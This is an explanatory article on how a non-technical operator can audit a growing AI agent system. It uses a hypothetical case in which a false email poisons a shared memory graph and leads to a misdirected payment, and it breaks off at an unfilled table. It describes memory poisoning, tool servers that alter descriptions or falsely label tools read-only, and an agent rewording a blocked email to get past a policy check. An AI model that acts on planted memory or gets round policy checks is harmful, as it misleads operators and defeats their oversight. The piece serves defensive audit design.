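# Keeping a growing AI agent system auditable by its human operator

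## What does it mean to audit an AI agent system?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, and the software carries out the action and returns the result to the model. An AI agent system is one or more agents with their tools, memory, instructions and permissions, and the software that connects them. Auditing such a system means using the evidence it left behind to establish what it did, whether the rules permitted it, and who or what was responsible.

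The operator has the most immediate interest in this question, because the operator runs the system, decides what to add to it and is responsible for what it does. Operators may be programmers or bookkeepers, and most bookkeepers have never opened a log file.

The need for such audits is fairly new. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) traces the change through coding assistants. Users of early assistants pasted in code and read a suggestion, all in one exchange. A current assistant goes through a collection of files, plans a change in several steps, edits the files and runs the result on the user's machine. An agent's bad edit, email or payment takes effect before anyone reads about it, whereas a bad suggestion does no harm until someone acts on it.

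### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop for OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* covers the same ground for Anthropic's. Apart from vocabulary the two accounts match:

1. Context goes in. The software assembles a text for the model out of the operator's request, some standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far.
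2. The model requests an action. It produces more text, which contains an answer for the operator, a request to use a tool ("find unpaid invoices from March"), or both.
3. The software acts. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software has to run the tool, provided the permission settings allow it.
4. The result comes back. The software adds it to the context and sends the longer text to the model again.

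The cycle repeats until the model produces a text with no tool request in it, which the operator receives as the final answer. (Bolin uses "turn" for the whole journey from request to answer and Anthropic uses it for a single pass, so nobody should compare counts of turns across the two products.)

In Anthropic's worked example, a user asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again. It then tells the user in one sentence that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. Bolin notes that one request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and that an agent's output includes the changes it made along the way as well as its closing message. The operator normally reads only the closing message, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it matches the agent's actions. Asking the agent afterwards why it did something only produces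 more text from the same model, and Zhu and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation behind the original output.

The context is also a poor record of what happened. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and when a conversation nears that limit, OpenAI's software replaces it with a shorter version, part of which is encrypted. Late in a long task, the model may be working from text that the operator has never seen and could not read. Auditing the task therefore requires a log, a stored sequence of records of what the system did, which the software keeps separate from the conversation.

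The operator controls the agent's loop mainly through permissions. As Anthropic puts it, the model picks the tools and the operator controls whether the calls run. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026), a published standard for connecting models to outside tools, similarly describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

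Three additions turn a single agent with a few tools into something larger.

A tool server is a separate program, often run by another company, that offers actions the agent can call. The Model Context Protocol exists partly to connect such programs to AI systems. A tool server gives the agent new abilities, often several at once, and does the work outside the agent system, so the operator may see only the request and the result.

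A subagent is an agent that runs its own loop and does part of the work for a lead agent, which receives the operator's request. Subagents add hand-overs, in which one model writes instructions for another and reads its report, usually with no person watching.

A memory graph is a lasting store of facts that agents read and write across sessions. Its nodes are things, and its links are the relations between them. Because the store persists, earlier sessions can affect later ones. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that a poisoned entry from one ordinary session can take effect long after that session has ended.

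### The Arden payment

In a hypothetical example, a bookkeeper runs an office assistant that starts in January as one agent with 3 tools. By spring it has 40 tools on 6 tool servers, a lead agent with 4 subagents, and a memory graph of 2,000 facts.

On 14 March someone sends an email claiming that Arden Paper, a supplier, has new bank details. The mail subagent stores the details in the memory graph. On 2 April the invoice subagent retrieves them from the graph and drafts a payment of £4,200, which the bookkeeper approves. On 9 April the real Arden Paper asks for its money.

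No part of the system broke down. The mail subagent filed what an email contained, the invoice subagent used what was on file, and the bookkeeper approved a payment to a supplier she did owe. The draft came nineteen days after the false entry, and another week passed before anyone had a reason to look. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, distinguishes what happened in a run, what influenced the outcome, and what evidence supported it. It notes that a false item in memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. Here, the stored bank details caused the payment to Arden, but the only evidence for them was a false email.

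### Four questions about one payment

Several related fields deal with records of what AI systems do, and people can easily mistake a product from one field for a solution to a problem in another. The draft payment of 2 April shows how these fields differ.

Observability means that an engineer can see which steps the system ran, in what order and with what result. With decent tools, the engineer would see that the invoice subagent read from the memory graph, called the payment tool and received a success message, so the system would appear healthy.

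Monitoring means checking whether something is going wrong that somebody should stop now. A monitor could have raised an alarm on 2 April because the office had never paid into that account before. By 9 April an alarm would be too late, but an auditor would be very interested in a record that one went off and that someone dismissed it.

Zhu and colleagues define interpretability as a person's ability to understand the cause of a decision or the logic of a model. Applied to a model's internals, it means asking why this model produced this account number from this context. In Arden's case, the number was probably in the context and the model copied it. Finding out how the number got there would mean looking at emails and memory entries, because the model's internals would not show it.

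An AI agent system is auditable if someone can establish, after 9 April, what happened on 2 April, whether the rules permitted it, and who or what was responsible, using evidence that would stand up in a dispute.

Of the other three, observability is the closest to auditability and the one most often offered as a substitute. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents*, a position paper, that observability is not enough, because a dashboard can hold every prompt and the name of every tool and still lack the approvals, the identity of the caller, or any protection against later alteration. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) make the same complaint about payments in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They write that traditional logs typically contain the bare event ("payment executed") with no clear link to what the user wanted, who approved it or which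 agent passed the job to which. Their paper is an individual working draft that no standards body has adopted, but the complaint does not depend on the design they propose. They also limit auditing to proof after the fact and leave real-time uses of the same records out of scope.

Better prevention does not remove the need for auditing either. Nian and colleagues agree that blocking bad actions as they occur matters a great deal, but they note that people will still want blocked actions explained and allowed ones traced. They also argue that even a perfectly aligned model, meaning one with the right aims, cannot be audited if the system around it keeps poor records. If every model in the Arden case were replaced with a better-aligned one, the bookkeeper still couldn't tell from a log of bare events where the account number came from.

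### A verdict with five parts

Nian and colleagues also give the most explicit account so far of what an audit needs. They first distinguish three terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility where it did not. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

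The difference matters because of timing. The bookkeeper wants accountability on 9 April, and the auditing can start that day. But the system's auditability depends on what the software saved on 14 March and 2 April. Nian and colleagues point out that if the software didn't record a detail, and the detail left no trace in anything that survives, no later analysis can recover it.

They next ask what a defensible audit would deliver at the end, and answer with a verdict of five parts:

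V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Each part needs its own kind of evidence, and that is where their five dimensions of auditability come from.

| Part of the verdict | Dimension | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| s, the action under audit | Action recoverability | What happened? |
| c, the context of the action | Lifecycle coverage | In what circumstances? |
| ν, the ruling ("comply" or "violate") | Policy checkability | Can the record settle whether the rules permitted it? |
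| r, the responsible component or chain | Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? |
| σ, the guarantee on the record | Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? |

Each can fail while the other four hold. Nian and colleagues illustrate a failure of action recoverability with a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data that came back. The Arden equivalent is a log entry for the payment draft with no account number, which leaves nobody able to reconstruct the action.

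Lifecycle coverage concerns the stages around an action, such as retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-overs. In Nian and colleagues' example, an agent sends an email, but the log omits that a policy check blocked the first version, that the agent reworded it and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without a record of those stages, an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent found a way around the rules. For the bookkeeper, the most important stage is her own approval, including what she had in front of her when she gave it.

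Policy checkability depends on what the log records, because a check can find that an action complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. Suppose the office requires the bookkeeper to approve every payment. The record of 2 April shows her approval, so the outcome is "comply", even though the money was lost. Suppose the office also requires someone to phone the supplier, on a number already on file, before anyone pays into a changed account. If the log has no field for such a call, the outcome is "undecidable", however many other events the log contains. Nian and colleagues prove a small proposition to this effect, which they describe as "not a deep result" but a consequential one. Whoever chooses the fields of a log also chooses, perhaps without noticing, which questions can be answered from it. The framework covers only structural rules like these, which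 a machine can check, and so excludes a rule such as "Do not pay fraudsters".

To attribute responsibility, an auditor needs the whole chain from the person who made the request, through each agent and tool, to the final action. Logs often record only the last link, which for Arden is the invoice subagent. A single chain would not be enough here, because a second chain runs from the email through the mail subagent into the memory graph and meets the first on 2 April. Nian and colleagues say that when several components jointly produce an outcome, the auditor has to recover a network of influences.

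The other four questions depend on evidence integrity. If someone, or the agent itself, could have altered the log after 2 April, the log is of little use for answering them in a dispute with a bank. Kühlewind and Birkholz have a related reason for wanting the record store to be separate from the agent. An agent that records itself can produce useful data, but it cannot, on its own, give an outside party proof that no one can later deny.

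Nian and colleagues compared eleven earlier works with their five-item list and found that none covered all of it, with integrity and lifecycle coverage the most neglected. They did the grading themselves, though, and the experiments in the paper use tools they built. They have not yet completed an audit of any deployed system, and they say they have no formal proof that the list is complete. Their argument for five items depends on what they think an audit's verdict must deliver, so anyone who thinks a good audit must deliver more will want a longer list.

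### A complete record that the operator cannot read

Nian and colleagues consider candidates for a sixth dimension, but say each is either already covered by the five or, like privacy, a constraint on how to design an audit. They put interpretability in the first group because record fidelity, one of their measures of action recoverability, "largely" captures it. Record fidelity is the share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect that the record preserves, averaged over the recorded actions.

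Perfect record fidelity does not by itself make a system auditable for an operator without technical training. Suppose the assistant's log were perfect on all five dimensions, with every field complete and each entry linked to its neighbours and digitally signed. After five agents had worked with 40 tools for weeks, the log could easily run to thousands of entries. The bookkeeper needs two of them. On 14 March, the mail subagent wrote an account number to a node for Arden Paper and gave an email's identifier as the source. On 2 April, the invoice subagent read that node. She does not know that these entries exist or how to search for them, and if she came across one, she would see mostly codes.

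The formal definition also has no term for a reader. It defines an execution as auditable with respect to a set of policies, a record and a list of thresholds. Because of how the measures work, more detail about an action already in the log can raise the scores or leave them unchanged, but never lower them. Ten thousand more lines of detail could therefore not make the assistant less auditable under the definition, though they might well keep the bookkeeper from finding anything. The measure of delay also leaves out the reader. It is the time from the violation to the earliest moment at which the violation can be determined from the record. With the perfect log and the phone-call rule, that moment is 2 April, the day of the payment, although she only found out from the supplier on 9 April.

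This depends partly on what "interpretability" means, which the paper does not define at that point. If it means insight into the model's internals, record fidelity contributes little, because Nian and colleagues deliberately leave the model's hidden states out of what a log must hold. If it means that a competent technical reader can follow what happened, their claim is reasonable, since no reader can make up for a missing field and an expert with all the fields can follow most of what happened. They could add that software can read the log. Structural rules are those a machine can check, so the bookkeeper might simply receive the word "violate" without ever opening the log. That would help, but only for rules that someone wrote down in advance, and only if she understands that "comply" under the approval rule does not guarantee that the payment was right. Zhu and colleagues propose a better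 test, which judges explanations more by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures than by how accurately they represent the model.

Some readers will probably object that none of this matters much, because an expert can audit the system for the operator. Many people already rely on financial accounts they could not have checked themselves, because a qualified stranger has checked them.

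The reply is a good one for settling a dispute afterwards. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket, after the request has passed from the user's agent to a booking agency's and then an airline's. The user wants to know who was at fault so they can claim a refund, and a specialist could work that out some weeks later without the delay doing much harm. The same is true for Arden once the question is who should bear the £4,200. An expert's review is enough if the log still exists, the companies behind the tool servers will hand over their part of it, the expert is independent of everyone who might be at fault, and the sum at stake justifies the fee. It also helps if the findings refer to things the bookkeeper can check herself, such as the email of 14 March and her own bank statement.

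An expert is much less useful before anyone has noticed a problem, because nobody calls one in until something looks wrong. Between 2 and 9 April, nothing did. The bookkeeper also had no expert with her on 2 April, when her approval was the last safeguard before the money left. For that approval to be an effective safeguard, she had to be able to see when she gave it that the account number was new and came from an email. She likewise needs to see the relevant facts each time she decides whether to add a tool server or let a subagent write to memory.

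Experts also depend on operators for facts that no log contains, such as whether Arden really changed its bank, or what the office's rule about changed accounts was supposed to be. Zhu and colleagues suggest that expertise may itself bring bias, citing earlier research in which specialists trusted explanations that matched what they already knew. A bookkeeper who can't follow any of the record can't catch a mistake caused by that bias. At a minimum, she needs to be able to read whatever she is approving when she approves it, and enough of the rest to notice when to call for help.

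## Why does the whole become harder to understand as parts are added?

In January, the bookkeeper could probably have explained most of what her assistant did from its closing messages and her own inbox, because it was one agent with 3 tools. By spring, she could not explain the Arden payment without help. No single part had become harder to understand, and she may well have understood each addition when she agreed to it.

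As parts were added, the assistant could take its actions in more orders, its parts could affect each other in more ways, more history could change its behaviour, and the operator had more to read. These increases have different remedies, so it helps to count them separately.

### Counting what grew

An agent with 3 tools can make six tool calls in 3^6 = 729 different sequences, because it has 3 choices at each step. With 40 tools, there are 40^6, or about 4.1 billion, possible sequences.

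The figure of 4.1 billion badly overstates the problem, because most of those sequences are nonsense, such as drafting the same payment six times, and a competent model will never produce them. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that turns agents' logs into diagrams. The paper notes that an agent may use tools in a different order on different runs of the same task, but the diagrams also show patterns that recur from run to run. If the assistant has twenty usual ways of paying an invoice, the bookkeeper needs to know those twenty. But nobody can list the unusual ways in advance and check them.

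The number of interactions grows more slowly, but it is a more realistic count. Five agents form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs, and a sixth agent would add five more. In the bookkeeper's assistant, the lead agent hands out all the work, so only four of the ten pairs exchange messages. The other six are connected through the memory graph, which is how the false account number got from the mail subagent to the invoice subagent without any message between them.

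Errors can also become more convincing as they pass between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In chains, the error spread from one agent to the next. When an agent received it from several others, each mention made the agent more likely to adopt it. As a hypothetical example, if each mention has a 20% chance of convincing an agent, three independent mentions have a chance of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Three subagents repeating "Arden has new bank details" from the same email would look like three separate sources.

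History matters because a test covers the system only as it was on the day of the test. Suppose the bookkeeper asks the assistant on 1 March to prepare a payment to Arden, and it uses the right account. On 2 April the same request, with the same model, tools and instructions, produces a draft payment to the wrong account, because the memory graph changed on 14 March. If the 2,000 facts arrived evenly between 1 January and 2 April, about 700 of them arrived after her test. Repeating the test every morning would help only if she happened to test the supplier whose entry had changed.

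As the assistant takes more actions, the bookkeeper has more records to read but no more time to read them. Suppose each record takes 15 seconds and she can spare half an hour a day. At 60 actions a day, the January assistant would have needed only 15 minutes of review. At 1,200 actions a day, a full review takes 5 hours, so she can read only 120 records, a tenth of the total. To read them all in half an hour, she would have to spend just 1.5 seconds on each. If she picked her tenth at random each day, she would have a 1 in 100 chance of seeing both of the entries that explain the Arden payment.

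Fifteen seconds may also be too short, because a reader who takes the entries in order has to work out which steps depend on which. Wu and colleagues point out that neighbouring entries in a log can be unrelated, while a late step may use something the agent produced many steps earlier. They marked these dependencies by hand in 10 traces and found 234, or about 23 per trace.

Large companies have the same trouble. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, compare it to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of those in security operations centres report burnout. They recommend that companies log at a sensible level of detail and watch most closely where the stakes are highest. This is good advice for the bookkeeper's review of payments. If 12 of the day's 1,200 actions are payments,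 she can read all 12 in three minutes. But the action that mattered most for Arden was a memory entry made nineteen days before the payment, and the advice would have directed her to it only if that entry had also counted as high-stakes.

Recording more is not enough to keep a growing system auditable. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026), a review of 90 studies, concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

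### Why an explanation of the model is not enough

Researchers have made real progress in looking inside language models, and one might hope that a good enough explanation of the model would take care of the system around it. The argument against this has five steps:

1. An explanation of a model's internals covers one step, namely why this text going in led to that text coming out.
2. What an agent system does depends on many such steps, each of which works on the results of earlier ones.
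3. Much of what connects the steps lies outside the model, in the memory graph, the tool servers, the permission settings and the software that assembles the context.
4. So someone could have a perfect explanation of every single step and still not know why each step received the input it did.
5. The operator of a closed model cannot obtain even the explanation of a single step.

The first premise fits the research so far. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write that methods for reverse-engineering a model's computations still focus on a single inference step.

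Two hypothetical offices that run identical assistants illustrate the second and third. Only one office received the false email. Both invoice subagents copy the account number on file, and for the same reason, but one pays Arden and the other pays a fraudster because their memory graphs differ.

The fourth step is the most open to challenge, because one could string the single-step explanations together. But this requires a record of what passed from each step to the next. In a case like Arden's, that record, called a trace, would be enough to answer the question even without the explanations of the model.

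The fifth, a practical one, is that the bookkeeper cannot inspect the model's internals, though the company that hosts the model may be able to. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software that runs the agent sends text to that company through an API and gets text back.

A model's internals are still relevant. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers could identify a model's choice of tool in its internal activity, and could switch the choice by editing that activity. In one exploratory test on three models, the edit produced the full name of the intended tool every time with 5 tools on offer and 58–62% of the time with 50. The models belong to the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, whose makers publish them for anyone to inspect. Such work could help if the invoice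 subagent had seen both the old and new account numbers and chosen the wrong one, because the fault would then lie inside a step.

Chaduvula and colleagues tried to compare the two kinds of explanation experimentally. For single predictions, they trained classifiers to recognise adverts for IT jobs and used standard methods to rank the words that drove each decision. With the simpler classifier, the rankings changed little when they altered the text slightly (a rank correlation of 0.86). For agents, they collected traces from 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks, and used another language model to check each trace for six kinds of fault, with the task's outcome withheld.

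In the airline tasks, the fault that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones was losing track of the current state, such as acting on a booking detail that was no longer true. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. Applying a word-ranking method to the list of faults showed which ones went with failure in general, but not what went wrong in a given run.

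I would not rely much on these figures. They match 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's overview of the same runs lists 28 and 22, and the pattern did not appear in the web-research tasks. The study also never applied an internal method to the agents' own models, so the claim that such methods fail on agents is supported more by argument than by the experiment. It did not cover long-term memory or several agents at once, which caused the bookkeeper's trouble. Still, a trace shows the step where a run went wrong, which is the kind of answer she needs.

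### What researchers have measured

Researchers have mostly studied growth by measuring whether the agent still completes its tasks. Older studies found that performance drops as the list of tools grows. *LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 while lengthening the tool descriptions from about 8,000 to 120,000 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Performance fell by between 7% and 85%, depending on the model and the test. In *Try, Check and Retry* (2026), a model that saw the whole list of candidate tools scored 59.9% with 10 tools and 43.3% when irrelevant ones brought the total to 50. *ToolMATH* (2026) found that tools resembling the right one reduce performance further, especially in tasks with many dependent steps.

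*ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the most careful recent study, suggests that much of the loss in performance comes from the set-up around the model. It tested 21 combinations of model and settings on invented office tasks involving accounts, email, files and calendars, keeping each task fixed and changing one thing at a time. When the list of visible tools grew from 8 to 128, the success rate fell by 12.3 percentage points on average, or by 17.5 if the full list stayed visible throughout the task.

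Most of that loss came from a cap on how much the model could write in one response. When given a long list, some models reached the cap before calling any tool. Raising the cap sixteenfold reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7 in the six worst-affected combinations. The eight combinations that never reached the cap changed by at most 2.8 points.

So an agent with 40 tools doesn't necessarily perform badly. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) also supports this, though it tested only 10 tasks. An agent that saw every tool description succeeded 90% of the time with both 42 and 200 tools, but failed completely with 2,000, when the descriptions no longer fitted into the context. In "code mode", where the model writes a short program to call the tools, the agent still succeeded 90% of the time with 2,000 tools.

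For agents, the main evidence is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT. It compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements across six sets of tasks and 260 configurations, with the same tools and a matched computing budget. The effect of adding agents ranged from an 81% improvement on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, to a 70% decline on step-by-step planning, and averaged close to zero.

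| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | "Trace-level error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, results simply joined | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Lead agent that checks subagents' work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Lead agent plus direct exchanges | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The values in the last column reflect the extra work that coordination failures caused, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text of the traces. The value of 17.2 does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. In finished tasks, the independent agents failed 63.0% of the time and the single agent 53.4%, a rate only 1.18 times as high. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the arrangements, error amplification on its own did not significantly predict performance.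 The figures fit the idea that a lead agent which checks work stops some errors from spreading, but they are weak grounds for a rule about how many agents an office should run.

Evidence on the number of agents is also mixed. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) reports that performance kept improving up to 128 agents when the agents shared a common store of messages. It attributes the poor returns from adding agents in other arrangements to agents reading without limit.

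A system can become much harder to follow while its performance holds steady. A lead agent with subagents completed almost exactly as many tasks as a single agent, but took 27.7 turns per task instead of 7.2. At 15 seconds a turn, a reader would need about seven minutes to review each task instead of two. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, going from 42 to 200 tools left the success rate unchanged but nearly doubled the text the agent processed per task. Code mode used less than a tenth as much text with either number of tools, but a bookkeeper who wants to know what it did has to read a program.

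None of these studies gave a person a trace and asked what had happened. Xu and colleagues came closest, but they used a program instead of a person. For each failed run, they recorded the first requirement the agent had missed and the limit, if any, that had ended the run. The program used these records to identify which of three changes to the task had caused the failure. It was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same change and 54.8% for a program given only the number of tool calls. The labels could also be misleading. All 849 failures labeled as errors in choosing a tool came from runs in which the agent had made no tool calls. Nobody has shown whether a human reader would do better or worse than the program.

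### Can the operator rely on modules?

Engineers have good reason to doubt that a system must become impossible to understand as it grows. Large programs run to millions of lines, and no one person has read them all. Engineers divide a program into modules and learn one at a time, relying on a short description of the other modules' inputs and outputs (their interfaces). If that works for them, the bookkeeper should not need to understand 40 tools and 5 agents in detail either.

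It works for ordinary software when four conditions hold, at least roughly:

- The interface pins down what may pass through it.
- Modules affect each other only through their interfaces.
- A module that receives the same input behaves the same way.
- A module does not change without notice.

Tool calls partly meet the first condition. Each tool lists the fields it needs, so a payment tool can require an eight-digit account number. That prevents some mistakes, but a fraudster's eight-digit account number would also pass the check. Messages between agents are usually harder to check because agents write them in ordinary sentences. "Arden's details are up to date" could mean that someone phoned the supplier, or only that the mail subagent filed the latest email. Kim and colleagues also note that agents have to compress what they know into messages, which loses some of the information.

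The second condition fails when parts share a context. In ordinary software, a function that nobody calls doesn't affect the others. The extra tools in Xu and colleagues' experiment were useless by design, and none of the researchers' 13,158 test runs of them returned a record. Yet showing them to the model lowered its success rate. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a test of agents that operate a computer, found that even the order of the tool descriptions had a substantial effect, and that a model was less likely to use any tools when it was shown all 158. A shared memory graph also breaks the condition, since any agent that writes to it can change what another agent does weeks later.

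Language models do not reliably meet the third condition. When Xu and colleagues repeated some of their tasks under identical settings, 12.1% of the repeats differed in whether they succeeded. The operator of a hosted model also depends on its provider not to change it without notice. Kim and colleagues could not run one of their nine models on their last two sets of tasks because Anthropic had since withdrawn it.

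An operator can have some of these conditions built in. If the invoice subagent sees only the 6 tools it needs, the possible sequences of six calls drop from 4.1 billion to 46,656, and the other 34 tools can no longer affect its choices. If only one form can change a supplier's bank details, and the form requires a source and a confirmation, an email alone cannot change them. Accounting software already handles changes to bank details in roughly this way.

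Keeping agents separate also contains some failures better than others. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence* reports that a group of seven healthy agents scored 19.4% with or without an added agent that returned only error messages. That agent contributed nothing to the common store, so it did no harm there. The mail subagent, however, put a false account number in the correct field, and separating the agents would not have helped once the invoice subagent relied on that field.

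The modular approach therefore works better for tools than for agents that talk to each other or share a memory. Even with tools, the bookkeeper can ignore what happens behind an interface only if the program there matches its description. Other companies may run many of these programs.

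## What can the operator see behind an external tool server?

The invoice subagent drafted the Arden payment with a tool on another company's server. The bookkeeper's view of that server's work depends first on what passes over the connection. Many such connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) calls the dominant open protocol for agent tools. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target for the next.

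### From connection to result

In the Model Context Protocol, the operator's software is the client. Until July, a client and a server opened each connection with a handshake and could share a session ID. The July release dropped both (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the protocol version, the client's identity and a list of the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can answer it.

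A server that has to keep information between calls, such as the details of a half-finished payment, should now return a reference number, which the model sends back with the next call. The number appears in the operator's log both times, so an auditor can link the two calls. The auditor still can't see what the server stores under that number.

Next, the client requests the list of tools. The server returns a definition of each one, with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format that lists the fields the tool needs. The model uses these definitions to choose a tool. A payment tool might be named "draft_payment", with the description "Drafts a payment to a supplier and holds it for approval" and fields for the supplier, the account number and the amount. A definition can also include a title for display, which may be all the bookkeeper sees. The list can depend on the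 login, so a client with wider permissions may receive more tools. The client may also reuse a saved list for a period the server sets, which is five minutes in the example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

To call a tool, the client sends the tool's name and the values for its fields. The server can reply that it needs more input, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer under a new request number. Unless the log links the two requests, a single payment can appear in it as two. The specification recommends that clients show the values to the user before sending them and log tool use for auditing, but it requires neither.

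The server returns the result as text or structured data, with a marker for errors. The message "Payment drafted" is evidence that the server sent those words, but it doesn't confirm that a draft exists.

If the list of tools changes, the server should notify the clients that have subscribed. The notice doesn't include the change, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare. In the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python programmers, the server's author writes the code that sends the notice, and could presumably forget to. The client can also fail to act on a notice it receives. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, users complain that Cursor does not act on these notices in the middle of a session.

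| Step | What the operator's side can record | What stays out of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Server address, protocol version, login, time | Which copy of the server answered, and what code it was running |
| Tool list | The full definition of every tool on offer | The code behind each tool, and any tools reserved for other logins |
| Call | Tool name, all values sent, any follow-up question and answer | What the server does with the values, and which other services it contacts |
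| Result | The full reply and the error marker | Whether the reply is true and complete |
| Notice of change | The time of the notice, and the list before and after | Any change in behaviour that leaves the list as it was |

The right-hand column is unlikely to shrink soon. The protocol's logging feature lets a server send log messages to the client, but the July release deprecated it. The feature will work for at least another twelve months, but the Model Context Protocol project advises against building it into new software.

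### Three ways a tool can change

A payment tool that worked properly in January can work differently in April because someone rewrote its description, changed the code behind it or gave it wider permissions. Each kind of change shows up in a different place.

Suppose the company behind the payment tool adds "Use the most recent bank details available" to the tool's description without changing its code. The invoice subagent may then use the newest entry in the memory graph instead of the account number printed on an invoice.

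The client can detect this by storing a fingerprint, or hash, of each tool definition. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives, in practice, a different one. The client computes the fingerprint when the operator accepts the tool and again whenever it fetches the tool list, then compares the two. The fingerprint has to cover the whole definition, including the input format. The client should also keep the full text, because a fingerprint shows that something changed but not what. With 40 tools, the client stores 40 fingerprints, and the bookkeeper only has to read a definition when its fingerprint changes.

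The July release makes such comparisons more dependable. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool lists no longer vary between connections, so a different list under the same login should mean that the tools have changed.

A matching fingerprint only shows that a definition has not changed since the client stored it, so a description that was harmful then will still match. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a security scanner that covers both problems. It has a rule for detecting changes from a stored baseline, and it can connect to a running server and search the tool descriptions for suspicious instructions without using any of the tools.

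Now suppose the company changes the tool's code but not its description, so that the tool sends any payment under £5,000 immediately. The client computes the fingerprint from the definition, which hasn't changed, so the fingerprint still matches. The £4,200 for Arden would leave the account before the bookkeeper approved it.

She might discover the change by having the assistant draft a £1 payment to the office's own account and then checking the bank's approval queue. This test would work here, but it would miss a rule that applied only to payments above £1,000 or only to certain suppliers.

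An expert with a copy of the server's program can watch it run. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and Singer, 2026) describes a system that runs tool servers under controlled conditions and records signs of network activity separately from the abilities the server declares. A tool that supposedly only searches local files but contacts an unknown address would stand out. If the office runs the program itself and stays on one version, the code can't change until someone updates it, although the services it contacts still can. If the server runs on another company's machines, the bookkeeper can't watch the program run or keep it on one version, and has to look at the tool's effects instead.

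A tool's permissions can widen without any change to the tool itself. If someone reconnects the mail server and accepts a default that allows sending as well as reading, the server may add a "send_email" tool, which the operator would see by comparing the old and new tool lists. But a file-search tool may keep the same definition when its access expands from one folder to the whole drive. To find that out, she would have to check the settings of the outside account, where many services list what each connected program may do. A technical helper could also examine a server before she adds it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a scanner that reads a server's code and tool descriptions, reports high-risk abilities and suggests restrictions.

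### Why a read-only label is not proof

A tool definition can include four hints: whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. If the hints are missing, the client is supposed to assume the riskier answer for all four.

The server's author writes these hints, and nothing in the protocol checks them against the code. In a March post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

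A false label also makes the operator less likely to notice what a tool does. Clients mostly use the hints to decide whether to ask for confirmation, so a tool falsely marked read-only may run without the bookkeeper's confirmation. According to the March post, most clients treat installing a server as sufficient reason to trust it, and none of them show the hints in their approval prompts, so she would not see the false label there.

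During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a flag it can't trust. Hints are useful when the same organisation runs the client and the server, or as one signal among several. For a guarantee, the operator needs a limit that someone other than the server enforces. If the bank login she gives a server can only view the account, the bank will refuse a payment no matter how the tool is labelled.

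Even an accurate label can make a tool seem safer than it is. The tool that fetched the false Arden email only read a mailbox. But a tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has, as the March post points out, and this agent system could also write to a memory graph and draft payments.

### An inventory of servers

The bookkeeper cannot inspect six companies' code, but she can keep a page that lists the six servers. Two entries might look like this:

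| | Mail server | Payments server |
|---|---|---|
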